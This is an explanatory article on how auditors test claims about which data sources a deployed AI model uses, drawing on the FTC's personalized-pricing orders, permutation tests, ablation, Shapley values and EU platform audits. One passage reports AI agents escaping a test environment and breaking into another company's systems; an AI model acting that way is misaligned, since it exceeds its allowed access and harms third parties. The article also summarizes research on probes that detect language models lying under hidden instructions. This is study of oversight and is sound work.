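# How auditors verify which data sources a deployed AI model uses

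## What it means for a deployed model to use a data source

Companies and public bodies that run AI systems often make claims about the data those systems use. They may say that a price does not depend on who asks for it, that an advertising system ignores health and religion, or that a language model never trained on a particular newspaper's archive. The operator is whoever runs the system and makes the claim. The auditor is anyone outside the operator who tests the claim, such as a regulator, an accountancy firm, a researcher, a journalist or an expert working for one side in a lawsuit. A data source is any body of data that can reach the model, from a postcode typed into a form to the web pages it trained on. Auditors seldom see the whole system and mostly work from partial evidence, so before they start they need a clear idea of what would make the claim false.

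A dispute of this kind is under way in the United States over prices. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sent orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that the nine companies must document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set consumer prices and, in some cases, the pay of gig workers. They have 45 days from receiving the orders, so the first deadlines fall in mid-December. The orders are part of a market study and do not allege that any company broke the law.

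Several of the companies deny using personal data to set individual prices. Delta said it has never used, is not testing and does not plan any fare product that targets customers with "individualized offers based on personal data". Wenk (2026), in *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*, traces that sentence to a statement from the year before. KSL's *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* reports that JetBlue and Instacart also deny using personal information to set prices. Walmart's chief executive wrote in September that a shopper's income, shopping history or urgency won't change the price. Target makes the narrower claim that it does not use personal information to *raise* prices, which leaves open whether it uses that information to offer discounts.

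The doubts about Delta come largely from executives' remarks. A letter from Representative Chuy García's office (2025) quotes Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, on fares tailored to "that flight, on that time, to you, the individual". Delta has been testing pricing software from Fetcherr, whose chief executive has said that it trains its engine on "all the data we can get our hands on". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* objects that Delta denies using personal data without saying what data it does use. This is slightly unfair, because Delta (2025) listed seat demand, pooled purchasing data, competitors' offers, route performance and costs such as jet fuel in a letter to three senators. But these categories are too broad for an outsider to tell what goes into any one fare.

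Everyone here may well be telling the truth, because a vendor can train on a great deal of data while the airline keeps customers' names and histories out of it. Whether that is the case depends on how the data gets into the model.

### Three routes from data to output

The most obvious way for data to reach a model is in the request itself. Someone looking for a flight types in an origin, a destination and dates, and the system works out a fare from them. Delta gives these as examples of the "objective criteria" customers supply, along with how far ahead they book and how long they stay. Software can also add data the sender never typed, such as device type, IP address and location, before the request reaches a model. Delta's *Global Privacy Policy* (2026) lists all three among the information the airline gathers from visits to its website and app.

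A system can also look things up while it prepares an answer. In this process, called retrieval, a program searches a store of documents or records, picks out what seems relevant and adds it to the model's input next to the user's question. The "memory" that lets a chatbot refer back to last month's conversation often works the same way. Another example is Delta Concierge, a chatbot for members of Delta's frequent-flyer programme, SkyMiles. According to the terms of use, Delta generates the answers from what the member types and from information it already holds, such as the member's profile. Two members could therefore type the same question and get different answers. The model receives all this information as one input, but an auditor controls only the typed part and may know nothing about the rest, which can change from one day to the next.

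The remaining way for a model to use a data source is to train on it. A model is in effect a very large formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula that determine what comes out. In training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the operator later deleted every example, their effect would remain in the weights. A chatbot that recites a famous poem with no document open is relying on training data. So is a pricing model that raises the Sunday evening fare because Sunday evenings sold out in the bookings it trained on, even though it doesn't look up any bookings when it sets the fare.

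A deployed model can use the same data source in more than one way. A customer's purchase history might be part of the training data, and the system might also look it up when that customer returns. An operator could truthfully say that it never looks up a customer's history when it quotes a price, even though that history had shaped the model's weights. The senators who wrote to Delta in July 2025 seem to have had this distinction in mind. They asked separately which data Delta uses to train its pricing algorithm and which sources and platforms it gets data from to set customized prices (Senator Warner's office, 2025).

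### Collecting data and using it

Public argument about data tends to run together four things that an auditor has to keep apart. Take the reason for a trip. In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the FTC gives the example of a hotel that charges a guest more because data suggests the guest is travelling to a funeral. For an airline to do the same, all of the following would normally have to hold:

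1. The airline collects the information. Delta does: "your reason for travel" is in the privacy policy, as is demographic information from public records and third parties.
2. The pricing system, or the firm that supplies it, has access to the information. Here Delta has issued a denial, since it told the senators that it shares no personal information with Fetcherr.
3. Somebody feeds the information to the model, by one of the routes above. A database can sit on the same network as a pricing model for years without anyone connecting the two.
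4. The output depends on it. A model can receive a field and ignore it, if training has left that field with no influence on the result.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. The same policy allows Delta to send marketing offers based on modelling of customers' personal information, which sounds damning beside a denial of "individualized offers". But the denial is about fare products, and a promotional email is not a fare. (In the 2025 letter the wording was "individualized prices".)

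Accounts of an earlier FTC study show how easily the ability to use data is confused with actual use. In 2024 the FTC questioned eight firms that sell pricing tools and advice to other businesses. Fortune (2026) describes the January 2025 findings as showing that such firms *could* use a shopper's precise location, browser history and even mouse movements to help retailers tailor prices or promotions. KSL describes the same findings as showing that grocers, clothing companies and others *were* using outside firms to individualize online prices based on such data. The FTC, under a new chairman, now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from that study (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*), so its new orders go to the companies that set the prices.

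### Use as causal dependence

For most of these claims, only the fourth item on the list counts as use. A model uses a data source in this sense if at least some of its outputs would differ had the source been different or absent.

This is close to an older idea in computer security. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, studied how to detect what websites do with visitors' data, and they started from a property that Goguen and Meseguer had named noninterference. A system has it when changing the sensitive inputs, and nothing else, never changes what an ordinary user observes. Use is the failure of that property, and Tschantz and colleagues prove that such a failure amounts to a causal effect of the input on the output. In symbols, let *f*(*x*, *s*) be the output when the source contains *s* and everything else about the situation is *x*.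 The model uses the source if there is some *x*, and some pair of versions *s* and *s*′, for which

*f*(*x*, *s*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *s*′).

One of the two versions can be blank, to represent an absent source. Many AI systems give varying answers to the same question. For those systems, the comparison is between the probabilities of the possible outputs, because two individual answers might differ by chance.

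Under this definition, variation in a model's outputs doesn't by itself amount to use of a data source. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups had volunteers fill identical Instacart baskets at the same time, and analysed 193 of the 437 submissions. James reports that about three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with gaps of up to 23 percent, and that basket totals varied by about 7 percent on average. Instacart said it had assigned customers to price groups at random. If so, a shopper with a different history would have had the same chance of landing in each group, and the prices varied without using anybody's personal data. The test could not establish whether Instacart's explanation was right.

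A model's outputs can also depend on a source without making that dependence obvious. Tschantz and colleagues describe an experiment by Guha and others in which a profile presented as a gay man's was shown many more advertisements for nursing schools. Nobody reading those advertisements would guess that the profile's sexual orientation had prompted them. A source can also affect outputs indirectly through a proxy, which is another input that carries much of the same information.

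Because the definition includes the word "sometimes", an auditor can show that a model uses a source by finding one case where the source makes a real difference. A claim that the model doesn't use the source covers every customer and every request, including those no auditor will ever try.

The definition also requires people to specify which source they mean. Delta says purchasing data influences its fares "at an aggregated level", which means the model uses pooled data on what customers have bought. Delta denies something separate, that it uses an individual traveller's record to set that traveller's fare. If Delta's letter is accurate, swapping one person's history for another's would not change the fare, except through a negligible shift in the totals.

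Use is harder to judge for training data because the comparison is with a model trained without the source, which usually doesn't exist. Removing one page out of billions might also slightly change some output, so counting any change as use would include nearly everything in the training data. It makes more sense to ask how large the effect is, or simply whether the material was in the training set.

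### The vocabulary of evidence

Access largely determines how an auditor can look for dependence. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, roughly as any customer with an account can. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the weights and the computations inside the model. Tschantz and colleagues point out that traditional methods for tracking information through software assume access to the program, while someone investigating another company's website has little control over its inputs and a limited view of its behaviour. Orders like the FTC's instead produce a written account from the operator.

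Results from a black-box test are nearly always statistical. Suppose an auditor sends ten pairs of quote requests. The two requests in each pair are identical except that one includes a customer profile, and the one with the profile gets the higher price in nine of the ten pairs. If the profile made no difference and ties were impossible, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of nine or more heads in ten tosses is 11/1024, or about 1.1 percent. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the source has no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the operator is innocent.

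A test's false positive rate is the share of cases with nothing to detect in which it still reports a detection. In tests for training data, this is the share of texts the model never trained on that the test labels as training texts. An auditor who treats any p-value below 5 percent as a detection accepts a false positive rate of about 5 percent, so testing 200 sources that the model doesn't use would produce about ten false positives.

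Evidence from records and hardware relies on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even a comma in the file changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. An operator can therefore publish the hash of its list of training files in January and keep the list private. If it shows an auditor a list in June, the auditor can recompute the hash to check that it is the January list. A matching hash does not show that the list was complete.

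A signer computes a digital signature from a file using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature means that a holder of the secret key signed that exact file, though the file's contents may still be wrong.

| Route | Everyday example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the request | Dates and destination in a fare search | Outputs for requests that differ in one input; logs of what reached the model; signed statements from the hardware about which software it loaded |
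| Fetched while the system answers | A frequent-flyer profile behind a chatbot's reply | Outputs before and after a change to the stored record; sources cited in the answer; logs of what the system retrieved; signed statements from the hardware |
| Absorbed into the weights in training | Past bookings behind a demand forecast | Signs in the outputs that a text was in the training data; estimates of how much particular examples contributed; hashes and records of training files; proofs that stated data produced the weights |

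## Stating the claim and deciding what access the test needs

Suppose an airline announces that it does not use personal data to set fares. An auditor can't test this claim because it doesn't specify which data count as personal, whether training on them counts as use, or which fares it covers. A testable version might read: "For every logged-in customer in the United States who requested an economy fare from version 4.2 of the fare engine between 1 January and 31 March 2027, replacing the purchase history the engine looked up with a blank one would have changed the price by no more than one dollar."

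This wording specifies the source (purchase history), the route (a lookup at the time of the quote), the system version, the population, the period and the size of effect that matters. If any of these were missing, the two sides could later disagree about what the claim covers. Without the route, past bookings in the training data might count against the airline, and the auditor would need different evidence to find them. Without the population, the auditor might test with newly created accounts, which have no purchase history for the engine to use. The one-dollar threshold keeps trivial effects from deciding the verdict, but the auditor has to fix it before the test so that nobody can choose a threshold to get the verdict they want.

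The version and the period matter because operators keep changing their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the companies that build the most capable models. Each finding would state the model version and configuration it rests on, and would lapse when those change materially. The paper warns that a conclusion that was right when it was made can mislead people within days or weeks.

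The verdict can depend on the choice of measure, even when everyone has the same data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending in either group. Each side was right by its own measure of fairness, and more data would not have settled which measure to use.

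### Why "uses" is easier to establish than "never uses"

One clear effect is enough to establish that the fare engine uses purchase history. Auditors can send the same request repeatedly with and without the history and check whether the prices differ by more than chance or a routine fare change would explain.

No single test result can establish that a model never uses a particular data source. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an AI system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely by trying them out. Auditors who can only send queries have to guess which ones are worth sending.

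Clean results are still some evidence that an effect is rare. Suppose the auditor picks *n* customers at random, and a fraction *p* of all customers would get a different price because of their history. If each test reliably detects an effect, the probability that all *n* tests come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 customers and *p* at 1 percent, that is about 5 percent, so 300 clean tests are good evidence that the history affects fewer than about one customer in a hundred. They are weak evidence against an effect on one in a thousand, which 300 tests would miss about 74 percent of the time. Even 3,000 clean tests only lower the bound to roughly one in a thousand, so an airline that raised fares only for people travelling to funerals might well pass.

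Someone also has to decide which side prevails when the evidence is weak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it, to a legal presumption. If the presumption is that the airline ignores purchase histories, the auditor carries the burden of proof, and a small or careless test favours the airline. If the presumption is that the airline uses them, the airline has to show that any effect falls below the threshold, and a small test counts against it.

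If an auditor can inspect the deployed fare engine and confirm that it has no input that could receive a purchase history, this rules out the lookup route for every customer, which repeated testing can't do. A proxy might still carry some of the same information, and the inspection requires more access than an ordinary customer has.

### How auditors tested a "never" claim under the Digital Services Act

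Article 26(3) of the European Union's Digital Services Act is a rule of this kind. It forbids online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, sexual orientation or political opinions. The largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year, and they choose and pay the auditors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024.

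The accountancy firm EY relied on an allow list in its audit of YouTube. Advertisers there can choose only from approved targeting options, none of which uses a sensitive category. In its audits of Meta's Facebook and Instagram, EY cited contract terms that make the "data controller" responsible for the data in an advertiser's campaign. KPMG, another accountancy firm, tested whether TikTok's moderation system automatically blocks advertisements that use forbidden keywords.

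Solarova and colleagues object that these checks cover explicit rules but not the advertising system's actual effects. YouTube's allow list limits what an advertiser can request, but the permitted options may reach much the same people as the excluded ones. TikTok's filter catches only forbidden words, so a clinic's advertisement could avoid them and still reach users whose behaviour suggests they are ill. Meta's contract terms seem the weakest evidence, since they assign blame for misuse without showing whether any took place. None of the quoted checks compared the advertisements that reached people of different religions, for example.

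Part of the problem is that the firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits. The standard borrows its techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, watching procedures and interviewing staff. These techniques suit controls that will work tomorrow if they work today, but a recommendation system that keeps retraining on new data may behave differently after it is tested.

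The firms also interpreted the same requirement differently. Another article requires platforms to let users change how the recommendation system treats them. EY said it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options, but at Facebook and Instagram it confirmed only that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG tried to determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period and reported that it could not get enough evidence. TikTok received a negative conclusion and the others received positive ones, so TikTok seems to have been penalized because its auditor was candid. With only four reports and two firms, though, it is hard to tell whether the platform or the auditor made the difference. Solarova and colleagues also had only the public versions of the reports. The detailed technical procedures are in confidential annexes, so the firms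 may have done more than these versions show.

The proposed remedy is to add tests with simulated users. The worked example tests a related rule, which bans advertising to minors based on profiling. Automated accounts posing as 14-to-17-year-olds and as 18-to-25-year-olds, with the same mix of interests, would use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditors would then count the advertisements that matched each account's interests. Varying a sensitive trait instead of age would test Article 26(3).

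The proposed decision rule is unreliable, however. The auditors would conclude that a platform profiles minors unless the minors' accounts saw significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts. They could therefore wrongly reach that conclusion if they tested too few accounts, and they could clear a platform that profiles minors somewhat less than adults. An advertisement might also match an account's interests only because of the video it appeared beside.

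### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information to the black-box view, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access includes fine-tuning the model, or training it further. "Outside-the-box access" covers training data, source code, documentation and deployment details. They argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with only black-box access misses rare failures and can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test can also improve its results without fixing the underlying flaw.

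Cathy O'Neil, who does black-box audits commercially, rejected their objections one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on O'Neil's blog, mathbabe. O'Neil argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, such as whether an algorithm treats black patients badly, and that finding out why is a job for the engineers who will fix it. O'Neil also denies having to guess at inputs, because these audits use all the available historical data, which companies supply or regulators insist on getting.

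This answer works well for audits of harm but less well for claims about data. Historical records show how a system treated real people. But customers with different purchase histories also book different flights at different times, so a price gap between them may not come from their histories. O'Neil would leave that kind of question to the engineers. An auditor who holds years of a company's records also has much more than strict black-box access.

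Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They treat black-box access as the minimum and add further access depending on the audit's purpose. They start with black-box access because only the trained model shows how that particular system behaves. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the design and the training process.

Auditors can use other kinds of access to answer other questions. By examining the training procedure, they can find doubtful decisions. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional posts. An early audit of the procedure might have made the company justify that choice. The model's "skeleton", its structure without the weights, shows which inputs it takes and how its components fit together. When X, formerly Twitter, released the skeleton of its recommendation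 system, outsiders learned that about half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user follows.

The kind of access an auditor needs first depends on the claim about data. Testing whether a fare engine ignores purchase history starts with access to the running system, because the claim is about behaviour. The skeleton can strengthen the case by showing that the system has no input for purchase history. If the claim is about whether a language model trained on a newspaper's archive, a complete list of training files would be better evidence than any number of answers from the model.

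### When data and computing power can replace access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much access helps an audit. For each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out the audit. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it had, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained, which stood in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

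| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and larger probes |
| Detect whether a developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access to internals |
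| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

In the first task, data and computing power could largely replace access to the model's internals. For probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the average error in the estimated gap, which can range from 0 to 1, by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already has. A comparison of fares with and without a purchase history has a similar form, so the result probably carries over, though Goyal and colleagues did not test that.

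The second task gave the opposite result. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Access to internals raised the AUROC, but not by much. A neural network computes its output in successive steps called layers, and these classifiers had three between input and output. Averaged over all data and computing budgets, the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC. The layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes probes that had only one query per model to learn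 from. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference, and larger probes rarely helped.

This result qualifies Cen and Alur's claim, made two years earlier, that black-box audits of AI are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the system produced the reported answers from the auditor's inputs. An auditor who can't assume this needs separate defences.

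For the lie detectors, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which a hidden instruction told a language model to answer a true-or-false question either truthfully or deceptively. The average AUROC for the largest probes was as follows:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply and a summary of its word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the internal layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

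On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for one missing layer, but the four models differed a great deal. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without the layer gave a score of 0.88, compared with 0.98 for 100 transcripts with it. For Gemma, both gave 0.93, and for Mistral, the larger set without the layer scored higher, at 0.88 to 0.85. An access rule based on Qwen would therefore require more access than Mistral needs. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

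These scores apply to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For probes with internal access, training on more transcripts made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse on average, possibly because the probes were fitted too closely to the familiar kind.

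None of the three tasks directly tests a claim about data sources, and the classifiers in the first two had only five inputs. The researchers also knew the right answers when they trained their probes, which an auditor in the field usually would not. A better method might achieve more with the same access. A regulator therefore could not use the figures to calculate how many queries would substitute for access to the weights of an airline's model, but the figures do suggest that a black-box auditor who trusts the answers should ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

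### What auditors can ask for or compel

Brundage and colleagues list the information that a company might give an auditor. Access to the system ranges from ordinary queries to the model's weights. Information about the system includes its standing instructions, summaries of its training data, its version history, and logs. An auditor can also ask for internal reports, decision records, signed statements from management and interviews with staff, or can follow a process from start to finish as employees carry it out. The list also includes user complaints and public documents.

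To test the claim about purchase histories, an auditor might ask for the engine's input specification and logs, then watch staff trace one quote through the system. For a claim about training data, the more useful items are data summaries, the version history and records of computing use, which could reveal a training run the company didn't mention.

The list covers what a company could hand over, which is usually more than an auditor can demand. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside firms have grey-box access, and regulators have one of the two. Academics, campaigners and users have only black-box access. Regulators can also compel answers, as the FTC is doing with its orders on pricing. But the law also protects companies. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy act does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets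 in their risk assessments, and that the EU's data protection law calls for measures that are necessary and proportionate.

Auditors may see little even when a company lets them in. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

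If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, in line with existing standards for financial audits. They also recommend a fair process for settling disagreements. A refusal does not prove that the system uses the data, since the company may be protecting a trade secret or its customers' privacy. But an auditor who never saw the logs can decline to confirm that the airline ignores purchase histories, and cite the refusal as the reason.

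## Changing the inputs and measuring what changes

An auditor can test the claim about purchase histories by requesting the same fare with and without a history. This is a counterfactual test, which compares outputs for cases that differ only in the input being tested. It requires only black-box access, provided the auditor controls that input. Most of the work is separating the effect of the history from the many other reasons fares change.

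### From matched accounts to a p-value

The auditor creates accounts that are as alike as possible, with the same home airport, device type and settings, then randomly chooses which ones get a purchase history (the treated group) and which stay blank (the control group). Accounts that look identical may still differ in ways the auditor can't see, such as which server handles them. Because the assignment is random, those differences can correlate with the treatment only by chance.

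Apart from the change being tested, the treated and control groups have to do everything in the same way and at the same time. When Tschantz and colleagues tested whether visits to car websites affected Google's advertisements, they kept the control browsers idle for as long as the treated browsers were visiting those sites, so that the passage of time couldn't explain a difference in the advertisements.

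The auditor also has to choose in advance what to measure, such as the average fare, and how to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test. Suppose three treated accounts get fares of $212, $214 and $219, and three control accounts get $203, $205 and $210. The treated average is $9 higher. If the history has no effect, the six fares would have been the same whichever accounts had received it. The auditor can therefore go through all 20 ways of choosing three of the six accounts as the treated group and count how many give a gap of at least $9. Only the actual grouping does, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20. If the highest control fare had been $213 instead of $210, one other grouping would have given a larger gap than the actual one, and the p-value would have been 2/20.

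With *n* accounts in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* accounts out of 2*n*.

| Treated and control accounts | Possible groupings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 10 and 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 |

With three accounts per group, a one-sided test can't give a p-value below 5 percent, even if the treated accounts are charged double. A two-sided test, which also counts gaps in the other direction, raises the minimum to 10 percent.

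Collecting more data from each account doesn't solve this problem. In each of 20 runs, Tschantz and colleagues ran ten browsers at a time, sent five of them to car websites, and then collected up to 50 advertisements from each browser. A permutation test on the number of car-related advertisements gave a p-value below 5 percent in 18 of the 20 runs. A standard chi-squared test that treated every advertisement as an independent observation did so in all 20, with p-values as low as 3 × 10⁻³³.

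They then repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car sites, so there was no effect to find. Each of the permutation tests that had worked earlier flagged one run, about what a 5 percent threshold should produce, while the chi-squared test flagged 12. Advertisements shown to the same browser tend to resemble each other, so 500 advertisements from ten browsers contain much less information than 500 independent observations. The browsers also affected one another. In one trial, browsers running alone received 37 different advertisements in total, while those running alongside seven others received 25. A permutation test remains valid under these conditions because it relies on the random assignment and does not assume that the browsers are independent.

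The choice of measure can matter as much as the number of accounts. When Tschantz and colleagues tested only whether each browser had seen any car advertisement, not how many, the same data gave no significant result in any of the 20 runs. They recommend choosing the measure in a small pilot study. An auditor who tries several measures on the final data and reports the best one will get too many false positives.

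Tests of a language model can be simpler because the auditor can often start fresh with each query, without creating an account. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) tested how GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated the match between an advertisement and a search query. The test kept the advertisement fixed, changed only the demographic phrase in the query, and ran each version ten times. For nursing jobs, all ten ratings were "fair" when the query referred to a woman, and all ten were "bad" when it referred to a man. In a permutation test, that result is the most extreme of 184,756 possible groupings. For engineering jobs, seven of the ten ratings were "bad" for women and none were for men, which gives a p-value of 1/646.

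The researchers selected these examples because the differences were large, and the p-values are not adjusted for that selection. The nursing result would be convincing even if it were the most extreme of a thousand comparisons, but that many comparisons would probably produce at least one result like the engineering one by chance.

### Why a black-box test cannot give certainty

These experiments can reveal that a model uses a sensitive input because noninterference fails exactly when that input has a causal effect on the output. Auditors can therefore use the methods of a drug trial, with browsers or accounts in place of patients.

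Tschantz and colleagues prove that black-box testing can't establish with certainty either that a live system uses a data source or that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor concludes from a series of requests that a fare engine uses purchase history. An engine that ignores purchase history could have produced the same fares in the same order whatever the auditor sent, and the auditor would have wrongly reached the same conclusion. Similarly, if the fares show no sign that the engine uses purchase history, a different engine could have returned the same fares for those requests but would have responded to a different history. Both results hold even if the auditor sees every input and output, because the auditor can't return a live system to its earlier state and try the other input.

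Random assignment greatly weakens the first objection, because the recording would have to match a grouping that the auditor chose at random. With ten accounts in each group, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 184,756 times. Random assignment does not help in the same way with the second objection. Tschantz and colleagues say that a permutation test can provide evidence against noninterference but not for it. To show that a system has noninterference, an investigator would need a theory of how the system works and a proof based on that theory.

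A positive result also may not show which company is responsible. Google could pass information about a user to an advertiser, which then changes its instructions to Google, and Google shows a different advertisement. The experiment detects the combined effect of Google and its advertisers, which might disappear if Google were studied alone. Similarly, a test of an airline's website covers both the airline and any pricing vendor behind it, so the auditor has to specify whose use of the data the claim covers.

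### Removing inputs one at a time

An auditor who can set a model's inputs directly can use ablation, which means removing an input or replacing it with a neutral value to see what changes. *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, uses ablation to check whether a model complies with the data minimization principle in EU data protection law. The principle limits a model to the information its task requires. To check whether a model needs an input such as age, the auditor gives everyone the same age and measures how much the model's outputs change. If they hardly change, the model doesn't need age.

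Testing each replacement value takes queries, and an auditor may have many inputs and values to try. The researchers treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. The auditor uses the results so far to decide how to use the remaining queries. At a chosen level of confidence, the auditor can test whether a model meets a given standard of data minimisation, or find how high a standard a fixed number of queries can establish. Large changes in the model's output show that it needs the input, which helps an operator justify using that input but counts against an operator who claims that the model ignores it.

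Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace the input with a random value from the population instead of a constant. One of their examples is a moving company that might hire people for their strength or for their sex. The two are correlated, so a gap in hiring rates doesn't reveal which one the company uses. Replacing an applicant's sex at random while leaving the strength score alone breaks the correlation. In its simplest form, the influence of input *i* on the decision about a person *x* is

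Pr[ *f*(*x* with *i* replaced at random) ≠ *f*(*x*) ].

If 30 percent of the replacements change the decision, the influence is 0.3.

Both methods can miss an input that duplicates another. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Removing both inputs leads to a rejection, but removing either one alone still leads to an approval. An auditor who removed one input at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered.

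Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also measure the influence of sets of inputs, and they divide the joint effect among the inputs with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of teamwork. It adds the inputs one by one, in every possible order, and averages the difference each makes when it arrives. For this applicant there are two orders:

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
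|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Rejection becomes approval (1) | None (0) |
| B, then A | None (0) | Rejection becomes approval (1) |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values show that the lender used both facts, but not how it combined them. If the lender had required both a high income and large savings, each fact would still have had a value of one half, but removing either one would have led to a rejection. It therefore helps to also report the result of removing each fact on its own.

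The number of input sets to test doubles with each added input, reaching 1,048,576 for a model with 20, so auditors usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added. They also have to know whether a second input carries the same information as the one they are changing. An airline might store a purchase history in one field and a "customer value" score computed from it in another. An outsider who could blank only the first field might see no change in the model's output, because the score would still reflect the purchase history. Auditors need proxy tests to detect such stand-ins.

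### Customers who could not exist

Changing one input while leaving the rest alone can describe a person who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of past flights. The model will still return a fare, but it never trained on anyone like that, so the fare may be close to arbitrary. An auditor could then report an effect that no real customer experiences, and the operator would be right to object.

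Some versions of the Shapley method avoid testing impossible customers by averaging over real people who share the values held fixed. But they can give credit to an input the model never reads if it helps predict one the model does read. If the moving company looked only at strength, an applicant's sex could still appear influential. For a claim about use, this seems a worse mistake than testing a few impossible customers, because an auditor could wrongly accuse an operator of using an input it ignores. The more cautious option is to make only changes that could occur in real life and to check that the result doesn't depend on the strangest cases.

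Partial dependence plots can also miss an input that the model uses. To draw one, an analyst sets an input to a single value for everybody in a dataset, records the model's average output, and repeats this for other values. The curve shows how the average output changes with the input. A flat curve shows only that the average stays the same, not that the model ignores the input. If a long purchase history raised fares by $8 for half of customers and lowered them by $8 for the other half, the curve would be flat even though purchase history changed every customer's fare. A separate curve for each customer would reveal this. Each plot usually varies only one or two inputs, so it can also miss an input that duplicates others.

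### Testing live systems

The Instacart test matched its shoppers closely but did not assign them different data. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, ran it in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. Each of the 437 shoppers joined one of five sessions, and each session covered a single store, so differences between products, stores or times of day can't explain why 74 percent of items appeared at several prices. In one session, all the shoppers sat in the same conference room and still saw different prices, so the variation did not depend on where they were.

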